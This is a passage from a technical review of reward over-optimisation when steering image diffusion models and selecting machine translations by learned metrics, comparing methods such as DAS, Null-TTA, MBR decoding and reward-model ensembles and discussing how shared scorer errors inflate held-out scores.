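| Ensemble | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.62 |

Selecting the most attractive of 195 pictures did not improve accuracy, and slightly reduced it in three categories. LLaVA-OneVision was much better than the other scoring models at positions, but it takes 500 milliseconds per picture, compared with 25 for ImageReward.

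Riise and colleagues conclude that ImageReward suits simple attributes and LLaVA-OneVision suits reasoning. But part of ImageReward's advantage may come from its similarity to a model used in the test. The test measures colour, shape and texture with a version of BLIP, an image-and-text model, and ImageReward is itself built on BLIP. LLaVA-OneVision leads in position and counting, which the test measures with a separate object detector.

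### A reward that a blank picture can satisfy

Some rewards produce useless pictures even though they measure exactly what they are meant to. Ramesh and Mardani (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search*, steered by brightness and by compressibility, which rewards small JPEG files. Their sampler also searches over the noise added during generation. At each denoising step it runs 20 rounds with four candidates, each either a fresh random draw or a small change to the best noise so far.

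When large changes were allowed, the brightness reward sometimes produced completely white pictures, and the compressibility reward produced pictures of a single colour. Many small changes had moved the noise far outside the range of ordinary random draws, where the model stopped following the prompt. Neither reward depends on the prompt, so the score did not penalise pictures that ignored it.

At the setting Ramesh and Mardani recommend, the average brightness of 36 pictures from a small ImageNet model rose from 0.50 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, so most of those pictures must have been nearly white. They nevertheless describe such failures as occasional and easy to avoid with smaller changes. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, average brightness rose only from 0.48 to 0.71, and the search found milder shortcuts, such as blurring the content, shrinking or hiding the subject, or turning a photograph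 into a cartoon.

They also argue that search without gradients avoids mode collapse because it leaves the model unchanged. This protection is strong only while the noise remains a plausible random draw. Even then, selection can make the set of images less varied, as the ImageNet tests with CLIP and DINO showed.

### Direct noise optimisation

The same danger arises when a sampler improves the noise by following the reward's gradient. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) studied this method, called direct noise optimisation, in *Tuning-Free Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*. It generates a picture, works out how each number in the noise affected the picture's reward, adjusts the noise to increase the reward, and repeats. In a toy example, the model's outputs were points spread around a ring. Within 100 adjustments they had moved towards the local peaks of the reward,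 so the method can reduce the variety of the outputs as well as their quality.

To limit drift, Tang and colleagues add a penalty for noise that would be improbable as a random draw. The starting noise for Stable Diffusion v1.5 consists of 16,384 numbers. For ordinary random draws, the square root of the sum of their squares is almost always between 125 and 131. An optimiser that pushes this figure to 200 has left the range the model saw in training, and the reward may rise because the picture is unlike anything the scorer can judge. The penalty discourages this, but it can't stop the optimiser from finding ordinary-looking noise that produces a picture the scorer overrates.

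### DAS

Kim, Kim and Park (2025) introduced DAS, a particle method, in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*. DAS limits drift by aiming at the tilted distribution and uses gradients to propose better particles. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) explains that DAS also selects gently at first, multiplying the reward by a factor that rises from 0 to 1 during generation.

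*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared DAS with methods that retrain the model, using the aesthetic score as the reward. It held out ImageReward for evaluation and measured variety as the average visual difference between pictures. DRaFT fine-tunes the model by following the reward's gradient. The paper's own method, DAV, alternates between steering the model and retraining it on the steered pictures.

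| Method | Aesthetic | Variety | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAS | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV, steered again afterwards | 9.18 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| DAV with a KL penalty | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |
| DAV with a KL penalty, steered again | 8.66 | 0.58 | 1.14 |

DAS reached the same aesthetic score as DRaFT without losing variety, and ImageReward rose instead of falling. DRaFT's ImageReward differed a lot between runs, but its loss of variety was consistent. When a model learned from its own steered outputs in DAV, variety fell from 0.65 to 0.53, and a KL penalty against moving away from the original model prevented some of that loss.

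### Null-TTA

Kim, Gouk and Hospedales (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation*, leave the noise alone and change how the model represents an empty prompt. Image models commonly make two predictions at each step, one with the user's prompt and one with an empty prompt, and combine them:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{empty}} + s\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{empty}})$$

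Here each ε is a prediction of the noise in the picture, and s sets how strongly the prompt affects the result. Null-TTA adjusts the list of numbers that represents the empty prompt to raise the reward. One penalty limits the change in the combined prediction, and another limits the change in the list. Both penalties start strong and weaken as the predicted picture becomes clearer. The sampler then draws three possible next states and keeps the best.

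The reasoning behind Null-TTA is that changes to a text representation tend to alter a picture's meaning, whereas changes to noise can add patterns that please the scorer but mean nothing to a person. Kim, Gouk and Hospedales tested this on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with PickScore as the reward and the other three scores held out:

| Method | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
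| Base model | 0.218 | 0.339 | 5.232 | 0.279 |
| Direct noise optimisation | 0.289 | 0.396 | 5.075 | 0.290 |
| DAS | 0.258 | 0.871 | 5.382 | 0.289 |
| Null-TTA | 0.315 | 0.946 | 5.431 | 0.294 |

Direct noise optimisation raised PickScore more than DAS did, but its aesthetic score fell and its ImageReward barely rose. Null-TTA scored best on all four metrics. With HPS as the reward, Null-TTA took about 9 minutes per picture to reach an HPS of 0.375, while direct noise optimisation took about 20.

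Null-TTA doesn't make a bad reward safe to optimise. When the reward favoured small JPEG files, Null-TTA reduced the average size from 81 to 34 kilobytes, but ImageReward fell from 0.338 to −0.893, so text representations can evidently produce plain, empty images too. Direct noise optimisation reached 30 kilobytes and an ImageReward of −1.541. Both methods also lowered PickScore, HPS and the aesthetic score.

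### Trust-region twisted sampling

Wang and colleagues ran their sampler on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with ImageReward as the reward. After a round with four particles, the sampler changes the model's proposals to make high-reward paths more likely, then runs four more particles. A "trust region" limits the KL divergence of each update.

| Method | ImageReward | HPS | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.233 | 0.246 | 0.428 |
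| Best-of-4 | 0.750 | 0.267 | 0.599 |
| Best-of-8 | 0.945 | 0.276 | 0.670 |
| Feynman-Kac steering, 4 particles | 0.718 | 0.261 | 0.553 |
| Feynman-Kac steering, 8 particles | 0.930 | 0.270 | 0.630 |
| Trust-region sampling, two rounds of 4 | 0.979 | 0.270 | 0.601 |

Trust-region sampling scored 0.049 higher on ImageReward than Feynman-Kac steering with eight particles, but neither held-out score improved. HPS was unchanged and GenEval was 0.029 lower. The fall in GenEval amounts to about 16 of 553 prompts and could be due to chance, so it is only weak evidence of over-optimisation.

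The KL limit is meant to make learning stable and may not prevent over-optimisation. It limits the distance from the sampler's previous version, not from the base model, so several small updates can add up to a large change.

Best-of-8 nearly matched trust-region sampling on ImageReward and did better on both held-out scores. It also beat Feynman-Kac steering on all three measures with either number of candidates. Part of its lead on HPS may be because Wang and colleagues report the best score among the pictures each method produced. Eight independent pictures are more likely to include one that HPS scores highly than eight partly copied ones.

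### Are the held-out scores independent?

A held-out score is a good check only if its mistakes differ from those of the steering score, but many image scorers share a base model or have similar training data. PickScore and the version of HPS in the Null-TTA tests are both CLIP models fine-tuned on people's choices between pictures, and the aesthetic score is computed from CLIP embeddings. ImageReward has a different base model but was trained on similar human judgments of generated pictures.

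Suppose quality and each scorer's error follow bell curves with a variance of 1, and scorers A and B share half of their error variance. If selecting images by A's score raises that score by 2 points, quality rises by 1 point on average, but B's score rises by 1.5. Comparing the two scores correctly reveals that A's rise is too large, but B's rise is also larger than the true gain. If their errors were unrelated, B's score would rise by 1 point, matching the gain in quality.

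The PickScore results fit this pattern. The three steering methods scored almost the same on HPS, between 0.289 and 0.294, but ranged from 0.396 to 0.946 on ImageReward. Someone who checked only HPS would have missed that direct noise optimisation had gained little on other metrics.

A low held-out score doesn't prove that people would like the pictures less, either. Kim, Gouk and Hospedales asked 16 people to rank pictures from the three methods without telling them which method made each one. Null-TTA came first in 42% of 800 evaluations, direct noise optimisation in 31% and DAS in 27%. If PickScore steered those pictures, as it did in the paper's other visual comparison, the people's order of the three methods matched PickScore's, while ImageReward reversed the last two. The difference between those two was small, and only 16 people took part, but the result is a reason not to treat ImageReward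 as a true measure of what people prefer.

GenEval is a more independent check because it uses an object detector to test whether specific things are in the picture, rather than predicting what people like. It can confirm that there are two red cups on the table, but not that the picture is pleasant to look at. A fall in a held-out preference score is generally more informative than a rise, because errors it shares with the steering score tend to push it up.

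## Machine translation: metrics that share the same errors

Translation researchers often pay bilingual people to rate the translations that their systems select, so they can compare automatic scores with human ratings. The studies of steered text diffusion models mostly lack such ratings. In these comparisons, selecting by a neural metric often produces better translations, but automatic metrics overstate the improvement, even when the translations are scored with a different metric from the one used to select them.

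### Choosing the translation closest to the others

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding samples many translations of a sentence, compares each with the others and keeps the one with the highest average similarity. The rule is

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h\in H}\;\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y\in Y}u(h,y)$$

where H is the set of candidates, u is the quality metric, and Y is a set of pseudo-references, machine translations that stand in for a correct human one. The same samples usually serve as both H and Y. The idea is that a translation similar to most of what the model produces is unlikely to be far wrong.

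Suppose a model translates the German for "The ferry leaves at nine" three times, and the metric is the share of words that two translations have in common.

| Candidate | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Similarity to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The ferry leaves at nine. | | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B: The ferry departs at nine. | 0.8 | | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| C: The ferry leaves at ten. | 0.8 | 0.6 | | 0.7 |

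MBR picks A, which is correct. But B, an equally good translation, gets the same average as C, which would make passengers miss the ferry.

Reranking is a simpler method. It is best-of-n with a metric that scores each candidate against the original sentence, without a reference translation. Reranking 128 candidates takes 128 scores, while comparing every candidate with every pseudo-reference takes about 16,000.

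The extra comparisons can cancel some of the metric's errors. Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws*, split the error of the averaged score into two parts. If q is the quality that a person would assign to a candidate, s_j is its score against pseudo-reference j, and s̄ is the average score, then

$$(q-\bar s)^2 = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_j (q-s_j)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_j(\bar s-s_j)^2$$

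The first term is the typical error of a single comparison, and the second is the disagreement between comparisons. If q is 0.5, scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 average to the right value, but scores of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7 leave an error of 0.2, and more comparisons with the same result would not reduce it. MBR therefore offers little protection against a mistake that the metric makes with every pseudo-reference.

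These are the main metrics in the translation studies:

| Metric | How it scores a translation | Needs a reference? |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Overlap of word sequences | Yes |
| chrF, chrF++ | Overlap of character sequences (chrF++ adds words) | Yes |
| BERTScore | Similarity of words as a language model represents them | Yes |
| BLEURT, COMET | Neural networks trained on human ratings | Yes |
| CometKiwi | A relative of COMET that uses only the source and the translation | No |
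| MetricX, xCOMET | Newer neural metrics that agree closely with human ratings | Versions with and without |

### Automatic scores and human ratings

Selection by a neural metric can produce real improvements. In 2022, *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* compared MBR with beam search, which looks for the most probable translation. Professional translators rated the translations that MBR selected with BLEURT significantly higher. MBR with word-overlap metrics did less well.

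Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, then examined whether metrics measure such gains correctly, using 128 candidates per sentence. Compared with human ratings, neural metrics overestimated the quality of translations selected with the same metric, another case of the winner's curse. They also overestimated translations selected with other neural metrics, so evaluating with a different neural metric did not remove the bias.

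The same thing happened in the 2024 shared task of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tower-v2, which used MBR with COMET, came first in all 11 language pairs according to automatic metrics but not according to human raters. The organisers' preliminary ranking used MetricX and a version of CometKiwi, and Tower-v2 had used neither to select its translations.

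### Why another metric may be a poor check

Like many image scorers, most neural translation metrics have similar training data and architectures, so they tend to share mistakes. Pombal and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between COMET and BLEURT scores for individual translations, although much of it could reflect real quality, which both metrics are designed to measure.

Pombal and colleagues generated 20 candidate Chinese translations of each English sentence with a 7-billion-parameter version of Tower-v2, then used different metrics to choose among them. The baseline is greedy decoding. Lower MetricX scores are better.

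| Selected by | BLEU | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric (greedy) | 44.5 | 43.2 | 87.2 | 72.9 | 87.3 | 1.40 |
| COMET | 40.2 | 39.8 | 88.4 | 72.6 | 88.0 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 39.1 | 38.9 | 87.1 | 74.3 | 87.6 | 1.29 |

Checking the COMET selection with xCOMET and MetricX would confirm an improvement, but BLEU and chrF would show a large loss. Selecting with COMET slightly lowered BLEURT scores, and vice versa. In the other three translation directions that Pombal and colleagues tested, however, selection improved scores on all the neural metrics.

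Normally, a COMET gain of more than one point means that people would prefer the new system more than 90% of the time. This doesn't hold when COMET was also used to select the translations. Pombal and colleagues found that translations with no change in chrF gained almost two COMET points on average. They saw a similar distortion when they compared COMET with human scores from the WMT competition. About a third of the translations caused most of the disagreement between COMET and chrF, so an average over the whole test set can hide the problem.

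They also tested the usual advice to evaluate with a different metric from the one used to select the translations. For pairs of systems that included Tower-v2, they measured how closely each metric matched the human raters on which system was better and how clear the difference was. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, COMET, which had selected the translations, scored 0.828, no worse than MetricX (0.822) or xCOMET (0.820). The chrF metric scored only 0.596, so a metric from a different family isn't necessarily a better check.

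The correction that Pombal and colleagues propose, MintAdjust, learns to predict COMET's score from the scores of a group of other metrics, using translations that no metric has selected. It then replaces COMET's score for each selected translation with this prediction. Agreement with human raters rose from 0.678 to 0.685 among the strongest systems and hardly changed across all systems, at 0.828. The small gain makes sense because the other neural metrics in the group are partly biased in the same direction.

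Kovacs and colleagues instead changed the selection by running MBR with an ensemble of metrics. Human raters rated the resulting translations higher than those selected by a single metric. The formula from Kamigaito and colleagues suggests that this is because different metrics add disagreement between scores, so more of the errors can cancel. Adding metrics that all overrate the same translation would not help.

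### Numbers and names

A metric can agree well with people on average and still select bad translations. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used MBR decoding to translate between English and German, with 100 samples per sentence. When they used COMET as the metric, some of the selected translations had wrong numbers and names, even where most of the samples had them right. One translation gave 1980 instead of 1970 as the year a musician left his band.

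They then checked the numbers in about 2,000 sentences. About 4.5% were wrong with BLEU or chrF++ as the metric, compared with 7.2% with the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% with a 2021 version trained on more detailed error annotations.

To find the cause, Amrhein and Sennrich made one small change at a time to correct translations and measured how far the COMET score fell. Changes to numbers lowered it by 0.037 on average, changes to names by 0.068, and changes to ordinary nouns by 0.232. Changes to nouns still lowered the score about five times as much as changes to numbers when they used two human translations as references, so the rough machine translations that MBR compares candidates with could only be part of the problem.

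COMET had looked safer in an earlier test, where it mostly preferred a correct translation to a version in which only the numbers were swapped. Real candidates differ in several ways at once, so other differences can easily outweigh a small penalty for a wrong number. Suppose two candidates give the right departure time but are clumsy in different ways, while a third is fluent but gives the wrong time. If the metric scores the similarity between the two clumsy candidates at 0.6, and between each of them and the fluent one at 0.8, then MBR picks the fluent candidate, because its average similarity to the others is 0.8 and theirs is 0.7.

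Retraining only partly solved the problem. Amrhein and Sennrich added about 61,000 examples with altered numbers and names to COMET's 640,000 training examples and gave them lower scores. For translation into English, the match between numbers in the source and the selected translation rose from 90.3% to 92.7%, compared with 95.9% for beam search. For translation into German, it rose only from 89.1% to 90.2%. They suspect that the language model inside COMET represents different numbers in very similar ways, and that further training may not easily change this.

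### Newer metrics and Icelandic

Newer metrics agree better with human ratings overall, but they too can share errors. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) used CometKiwi to select among up to 1,024 translations. They used Qwen2.5 language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and judged the results by several other metrics, including MetricX and xCOMET.

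In English-to-Icelandic translation, every neural metric rose steadily with the number of candidates, while BLEU and chrF++ fell sharply for all but the largest model. Tan and colleagues read the translations and found that many mixed in words from unrelated languages such as Chinese. In one example, about the oversight of jails, the single sample and the best of four candidates were both largely nonsense, but the CometKiwi score rose from 0.298 to 0.311.

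Icelandic is a harder case than the large languages because the models write it badly and the metrics were probably trained on little of it. The sampler therefore had few good candidates to choose from, and its scorer couldn't detect the bad ones. Several neural metrics together would still have indicated success. The older overlap metrics were more useful because a Chinese word in an Icelandic sentence matches nothing in the reference.

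### Metric overfitting and singular value decomposition

Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) tested whether this problem depends on the metric or the version of MBR. In *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, they translated English into German with a small model, sampled 256 candidates per sentence, and chose among them with each of five metrics in turn. The table shows how much each score changed from a baseline without MBR when all 256 samples also served as pseudo-references.

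| Selected by | BLEU | chrF | BLEURT | COMET | BERTScore | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.8 | −0.5 |
| chrF | +0.1 | +2.0 | +1.0 | +0.6 | +1.1 | +0.6 |
| BLEURT | −1.4 | −0.1 | +7.4 | +2.0 | +0.9 | +1.2 |
| COMET | −0.5 | +0.5 | +3.3 | +8.0 | +0.9 | +4.9 |
| BERTScore | 0.0 | +1.0 | +0.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 | −0.1 |

Each metric's score rose most when MBR used that metric to select translations. The pattern was similar for two other versions of MBR, for German-to-English translation and for news summarisation. Soetedjo and colleagues call this overfitting, but an unequal gain isn't harmful in itself. Selection by chrF raised all six scores. The large rise in CometKiwi after selection by COMET is weak evidence of better quality, because the two metrics are closely related.

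Soetedjo and colleagues also state that larger pools make overfitting worse, because they give the sampler more chances to exploit a metric's quirks. That is plausible, but their main experiment doesn't show it, because they kept the number of candidates at 256 and varied only the number of pseudo-references. Adding candidates increases the chance of finding an overrated one, while adding pseudo-references makes each candidate's average score steadier. In standard MBR, going from 4 to 256 pseudo-references raised all six scores, whichever metric was used for selection.

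Their remedy, SVD-MBR, treats the scores as a table M with a row for each candidate and a column for each pseudo-reference. After putting the scores on a standard scale, it uses singular value decomposition to write the table as a sum of simple patterns and keeps only the strongest k:

$$M \approx \sum_{c=1}^{k}\sigma_c\,u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Here u_c contains one number per candidate, v_c contains one number per pseudo-reference, and σ_c is the strength of the pattern. The sampler then averages each row as usual. With k = 1, this amounts to taking a weighted average instead of a plain one. Pseudo-references that follow the main pattern count for more, so an odd score from one unusual pseudo-reference has less influence.

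The method worked best with BLEURT. At k = 1, it recovered 0.56 of the 1.38 BLEU points lost through selection by BLEURT, and gave up 1.01 of the 7.36 BLEURT points gained. The other four scores rose slightly. The average of the five scores not used for selection rose for 327 sentences, fell for 235 and stayed the same for 1,475.

With COMET, the changes were smaller, and at k = 2 the COMET score itself rose by 0.17, so the benefit there can't come from limiting that score. With BLEU, the method made the other scores slightly worse. In one case it replaced a correct German question about fees and customs duties with one about "duties or duties".

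SVD-MBR can reduce errors that vary between pseudo-references, but it cannot identify an error that they all share. If COMET overlooks a wrong year in every comparison, the candidate's high score becomes part of the main pattern. The ensemble of Kovacs and colleagues can at least include a metric that penalises the wrong year. Soetedjo and colleagues used no human ratings, so their results show that the metrics agree more closely, not that people would prefer the translations.

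### When people and metrics disagree

Human ratings are especially useful for interpreting a fall in BLEU. For the six language pairs with plenty of training data, Tan and colleagues found that scores from neural metrics kept rising up to 1,024 candidates, while BLEU and chrF++ peaked at around 16 to 32 and then declined slightly. To see which metrics better reflected translation quality, they asked four bilingual annotators to mark errors and rate English-to-Japanese translations out of 100, using 50 passages for each model size.

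| Model size (parameters) | One sample | Best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 |

The annotators rated the selected translations higher for every model, so a small fall in BLEU didn't mean that selection had made the translations worse. BLEU compares a translation with one human version and penalises good translations that use different words. Some of the BLEU losses that Soetedjo and colleagues count as damage may therefore be harmless.

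Tan and colleagues had people rate only the two extremes, so the ratings don't show that 1,024 candidates is the best number. Quality could have peaked at 64 and then fallen part of the way back. The comparison may also overstate the practical benefit of selection, since a single random sample is a weak baseline. Greedy decoding would avoid many unlucky word choices with no extra computation.

Small models also look weaker in the ratings than on some metrics. For English to Chinese, the best of 1,024 translations from the 3-billion-parameter model scored 77.7 on xCOMET, slightly higher than the 77.3 for a single translation from the 72-billion-parameter model. In the Japanese ratings, the small model was still seven points behind. The languages differ, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but they are a reason to doubt that selection had closed the gap between the models.

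In both Japanese and Icelandic, selection raised the neural scores while word overlap eventually fell. The Japanese translations were better, but many of the Icelandic ones were unusable. Without ratings from readers, it is similarly unclear from the automatic scores whether steering diffusion text makes it better or worse.

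## Combining several rewards

A sampler that selects by several rewards can less easily exploit one scorer's mistakes, provided the other scorers don't make the same ones. The rewards may all estimate the same quality, as in the translation ensemble of Kovacs and colleagues, or they may measure different qualities, such as predictability and grammar. When the qualities differ, someone also has to decide how much of one to give up for the other, however accurate the scorers are.

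### Four rules and four winners

Let r₁ and r₂ be a candidate's two rewards. These are the usual ways to choose a winner:

| Rule | The sampler picks the candidate with |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | the highest w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ |
| Averaged ranks | the lowest (rank₁ + rank₂)/2, where rank 1 is the best |
| Worst case | the highest min(r₁, r₂) |
| Threshold | the highest r₁ among candidates with r₂ of at least b |

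Suppose a sampler has five candidate texts, each with invented scores between 0 and 1 for predictability and acceptability. The sum gives both scores equal weight, and the threshold rule requires an acceptability of at least 0.5. Each rule's winner is in bold.

| Text | Predictability | Acceptability | Sum | Average rank | Minimum | Predictability, if eligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.35 | **1.35** | 3.0 | 0.35 | not eligible |
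| B | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 3.0 | 0.50 | **0.70** |
| C | 0.55 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 3.0 | **0.55** | 0.55 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.80 | 1.25 | **2.5** | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| E | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 3.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A has the highest sum because its perfect predictability makes up for its poor grammar. When the scores are weighted, D has the highest sum if acceptability counts more than 1.22 times as much as predictability, and A does if it counts less. B and C are compromises, but neither has the highest sum under any positive weights, because some mixture of A and D beats each of them on both average scores. A mixture of two outputs is enough to reach any optimal pair of average scores.

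D has the best average rank only because E is in the pool. Without E, the other four texts tie at 2.5. Ranking also discards the size of the gaps, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 0.30. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, argue that converting scores to ranks doesn't by itself justify adding them up. They recommend fitting each scorer to a shared standard of quality instead.

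The worst-case rule uses only each text's lower score. It would rank C above a text with scores of 0.54 and 1.00, and one wrongly low score can make it reject an excellent text. The threshold rule picks B, which only just qualifies. It would reject a text with an acceptability of 0.49 however high its other score was, and any acceptability above 0.5 makes no further difference. If no candidate qualifies, the sampler must choose another way or return nothing.

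### Unequal scales

If we express acceptability as a percentage, A's score becomes 35 and D's becomes 80. D now has the highest sum, because a difference of a few percentage points in acceptability outweighs the whole range of predictability. A has the highest minimum, because predictability is now always the lower number and acceptability has no effect. The reward with the wider range dominates a sum, and the reward with the lower values dominates a minimum. The change of units doesn't affect averaged ranks, or the threshold rule if its limit is also converted, to 50.

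Adding a constant to one reward doesn't change which candidate has the highest sum, but it can change which has the highest minimum. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) explain in *Helping or Herding?* why this matters for reward models trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. The training uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so each model's scores can be shifted by a different constant for each prompt. The minimum or median of several such models' scores is then meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues correct this with a small training penalty that keeps the two scores in each pair centred on zero.

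Scale also affects how we measure over-optimisation, because the gap between a proxy reward and true quality depends on the proxy's units. As Wahi notes, the gaps for unrelated rewards are therefore not comparable without calibration.

### Adding acceptability to a perplexity reward

Wang and colleagues tested a weighted sum on MDLM, the small masked diffusion model. Their combined reward was

$$r(x) = -\log \mathrm{PPL}(x) + \beta \times \mathrm{acceptability}(x)$$

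They call the first part the "log negative perplexity score", which presumably means minus the logarithm of perplexity. They didn't normalise either part, so β sets how much acceptability counts relative to perplexity. At β = 0.40, raising acceptability from 0 to 1 increases the reward as much as cutting perplexity by a third. If the first part had been minus the perplexity itself, the same rise would have counted for less than half a point of perplexity, and grammar would have had almost no effect on the sampler.

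They ran Feynman-Kac steering with 48 particles, once with perplexity alone and once with the combined reward. They then repeated both runs, computing perplexity with a newer language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, instead of GPT-2. The table also includes their own trust-region sampler, which used the combined reward in three rounds of 16 particles. Each row covers 900 texts.

| Perplexity scorer | Sampler | Reward | Perplexity | Acceptability | Dist-1/2/3 |
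|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Feynman-Kac | Perplexity | 36.7 | 0.393 | 0.520/0.831/0.888 |
| GPT-2 | Feynman-Kac | Combined | 31.1 | 0.710 | 0.525/0.820/0.876 |
| GPT-2 | Trust-region | Combined | 29.8 | 0.727 | 0.488/0.774/0.833 |
| Qwen2.5 | Feynman-Kac | Perplexity | 10.2 | 0.564 | 0.442/0.721/0.785 |
| Qwen2.5 | Feynman-Kac | Combined | 11.7 | 0.739 | 0.463/0.736/0.794 |
| Qwen2.5 | Trust-region | Combined | 9.9 | 0.712 | 0.389/0.627/0.691 |

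With GPT-2 as the scorer, adding acceptability also improved perplexity, even though perplexity was no longer the only reward. One likely reason is that λ stayed at 10, so the extra term increased the total selection pressure. In the tilted distribution, a small increase in β changes the average perplexity reward by λ times the covariance between the two rewards. If predictable texts also tend to be grammatical, this covariance is positive and both scores improve. Another possible reason is noise. Wang and colleagues observed that GPT-2's scores are noisy from step to step, and a steadier second score may help the sampler keep the right particles.

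With Qwen2.5, perplexity got 14% worse when acceptability rose. This would make sense if the texts most predictable to Qwen2.5 were not the most grammatical.

When the sampler used only perplexity, acceptability was a held-out metric, so its rise from 0.223 in the unsteered model to 0.393 was independent evidence of better text. The further rise to 0.710 is weaker evidence because the sampler was then selecting for acceptability too. In the combined runs, the sampler steered by every reported score except the Dist values, which hardly changed under Feynman-Kac steering.

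The trust-region sampler looks much better than Feynman-Kac steering in the main comparison, but only the trust-region sampler had the combined reward there. With GPT-2 as the scorer, giving Feynman-Kac steering the combined reward achieves about 80% of the improvement in perplexity and 95% of that in acceptability. The trust-region sampler still has 4% lower perplexity and slightly higher acceptability, but distinct word pairs fall from 82% to 77%. With Qwen2.5, the trust-region sampler lowered perplexity by 15%, but acceptability fell slightly and distinct word pairs dropped from 74% to 63%. These comparisons aren't exact either, because β was 0.55 and 0.56 for the trust-region sampler but 0.40 and 0.30 for Feynman-Kac steering. Such specific values suggest that Wang and colleagues tuned them.

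### Changing the perplexity scorer

The perplexities of 36.7 and 10.2 are not comparable, because the two scorers, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, assign different probabilities and divide text into different tokens. The difference is therefore not evidence that Qwen2.5 produced better text than GPT-2.

Some of the published Qwen2.5 results also look wrong. The rows for the unsteered model and best-of-n match the GPT-2 rows in every number, including perplexities of 104.427 without steering and 44.109 for best-of-48. They were probably copied from the GPT-2 results, since two different scorers are unlikely to give the same perplexities to three decimal places, and best-of-n should have selected different texts. If so, the apparent fourfold advantage of Feynman-Kac steering over best-of-48 (10.2 against 44.1) is based on perplexities from two different scorers.

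Dist is calculated without the perplexity scorer, so its values can be compared across scorers. With perplexity as the only reward, replacing GPT-2 with Qwen2.5 lowered the share of distinct word pairs from 83% to 72%. Wang and colleagues think Qwen2.5 favours a narrower set of fluent continuations. Qwen2.5's scores may also vary more between candidates, in which case the same λ would select more strongly.

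Some texts that the sampler chose by Qwen2.5 perplexity alone were garbled. A text that began with "The book" later included "Acut Listnt", and one about a city turned into a string of years. A third, about a country's president, kept repeating fragments such as "Petut" and "plements resist". Repetition may explain the low perplexity.

The matching examples for the combined reward are readable but often false or absurd. One describes a book with three Grammy nominations, and another calls Oakland the second most populous city in America.

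Wang and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate patterns they had noticed, so they don't show how common garbled text was. The readable texts also came from the trust-region sampler, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the added reward. Average acceptability was 0.564 under the Qwen2.5 reward alone, higher than the 0.393 under GPT-2. Either the garbled texts were unusual, or the classifier is unreliable on text so unlike the sentences it was trained on.

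### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers who steer or fine-tune chatbots have tested combined rewards more thoroughly. They often use an ensemble, a group of reward models that each estimate how much people would like an answer.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared the mean score, the minimum score and a mean with a penalty for disagreement:

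$$\bar r(x) - c\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(r_i(x)-\bar r(x)\big)^2$$

where m is the number of models, r̄ is their mean score and c sets the size of the penalty. If one model greatly overrates a bad answer, the mean still rises, but the penalty grows as well.

As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger "gold" reward model stood in for human raters. With up to 12,500 candidates per prompt, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single model, or about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With these labelling errors, using the plain mean of the ensemble's scores still led to over-optimisation, while using the minimum or the penalised mean did not. In reinforcement learning, these two rules prevented over-optimisation only when combined with a small KL penalty.

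Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using real human preference data. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each. These reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data, but two that came from different language models disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

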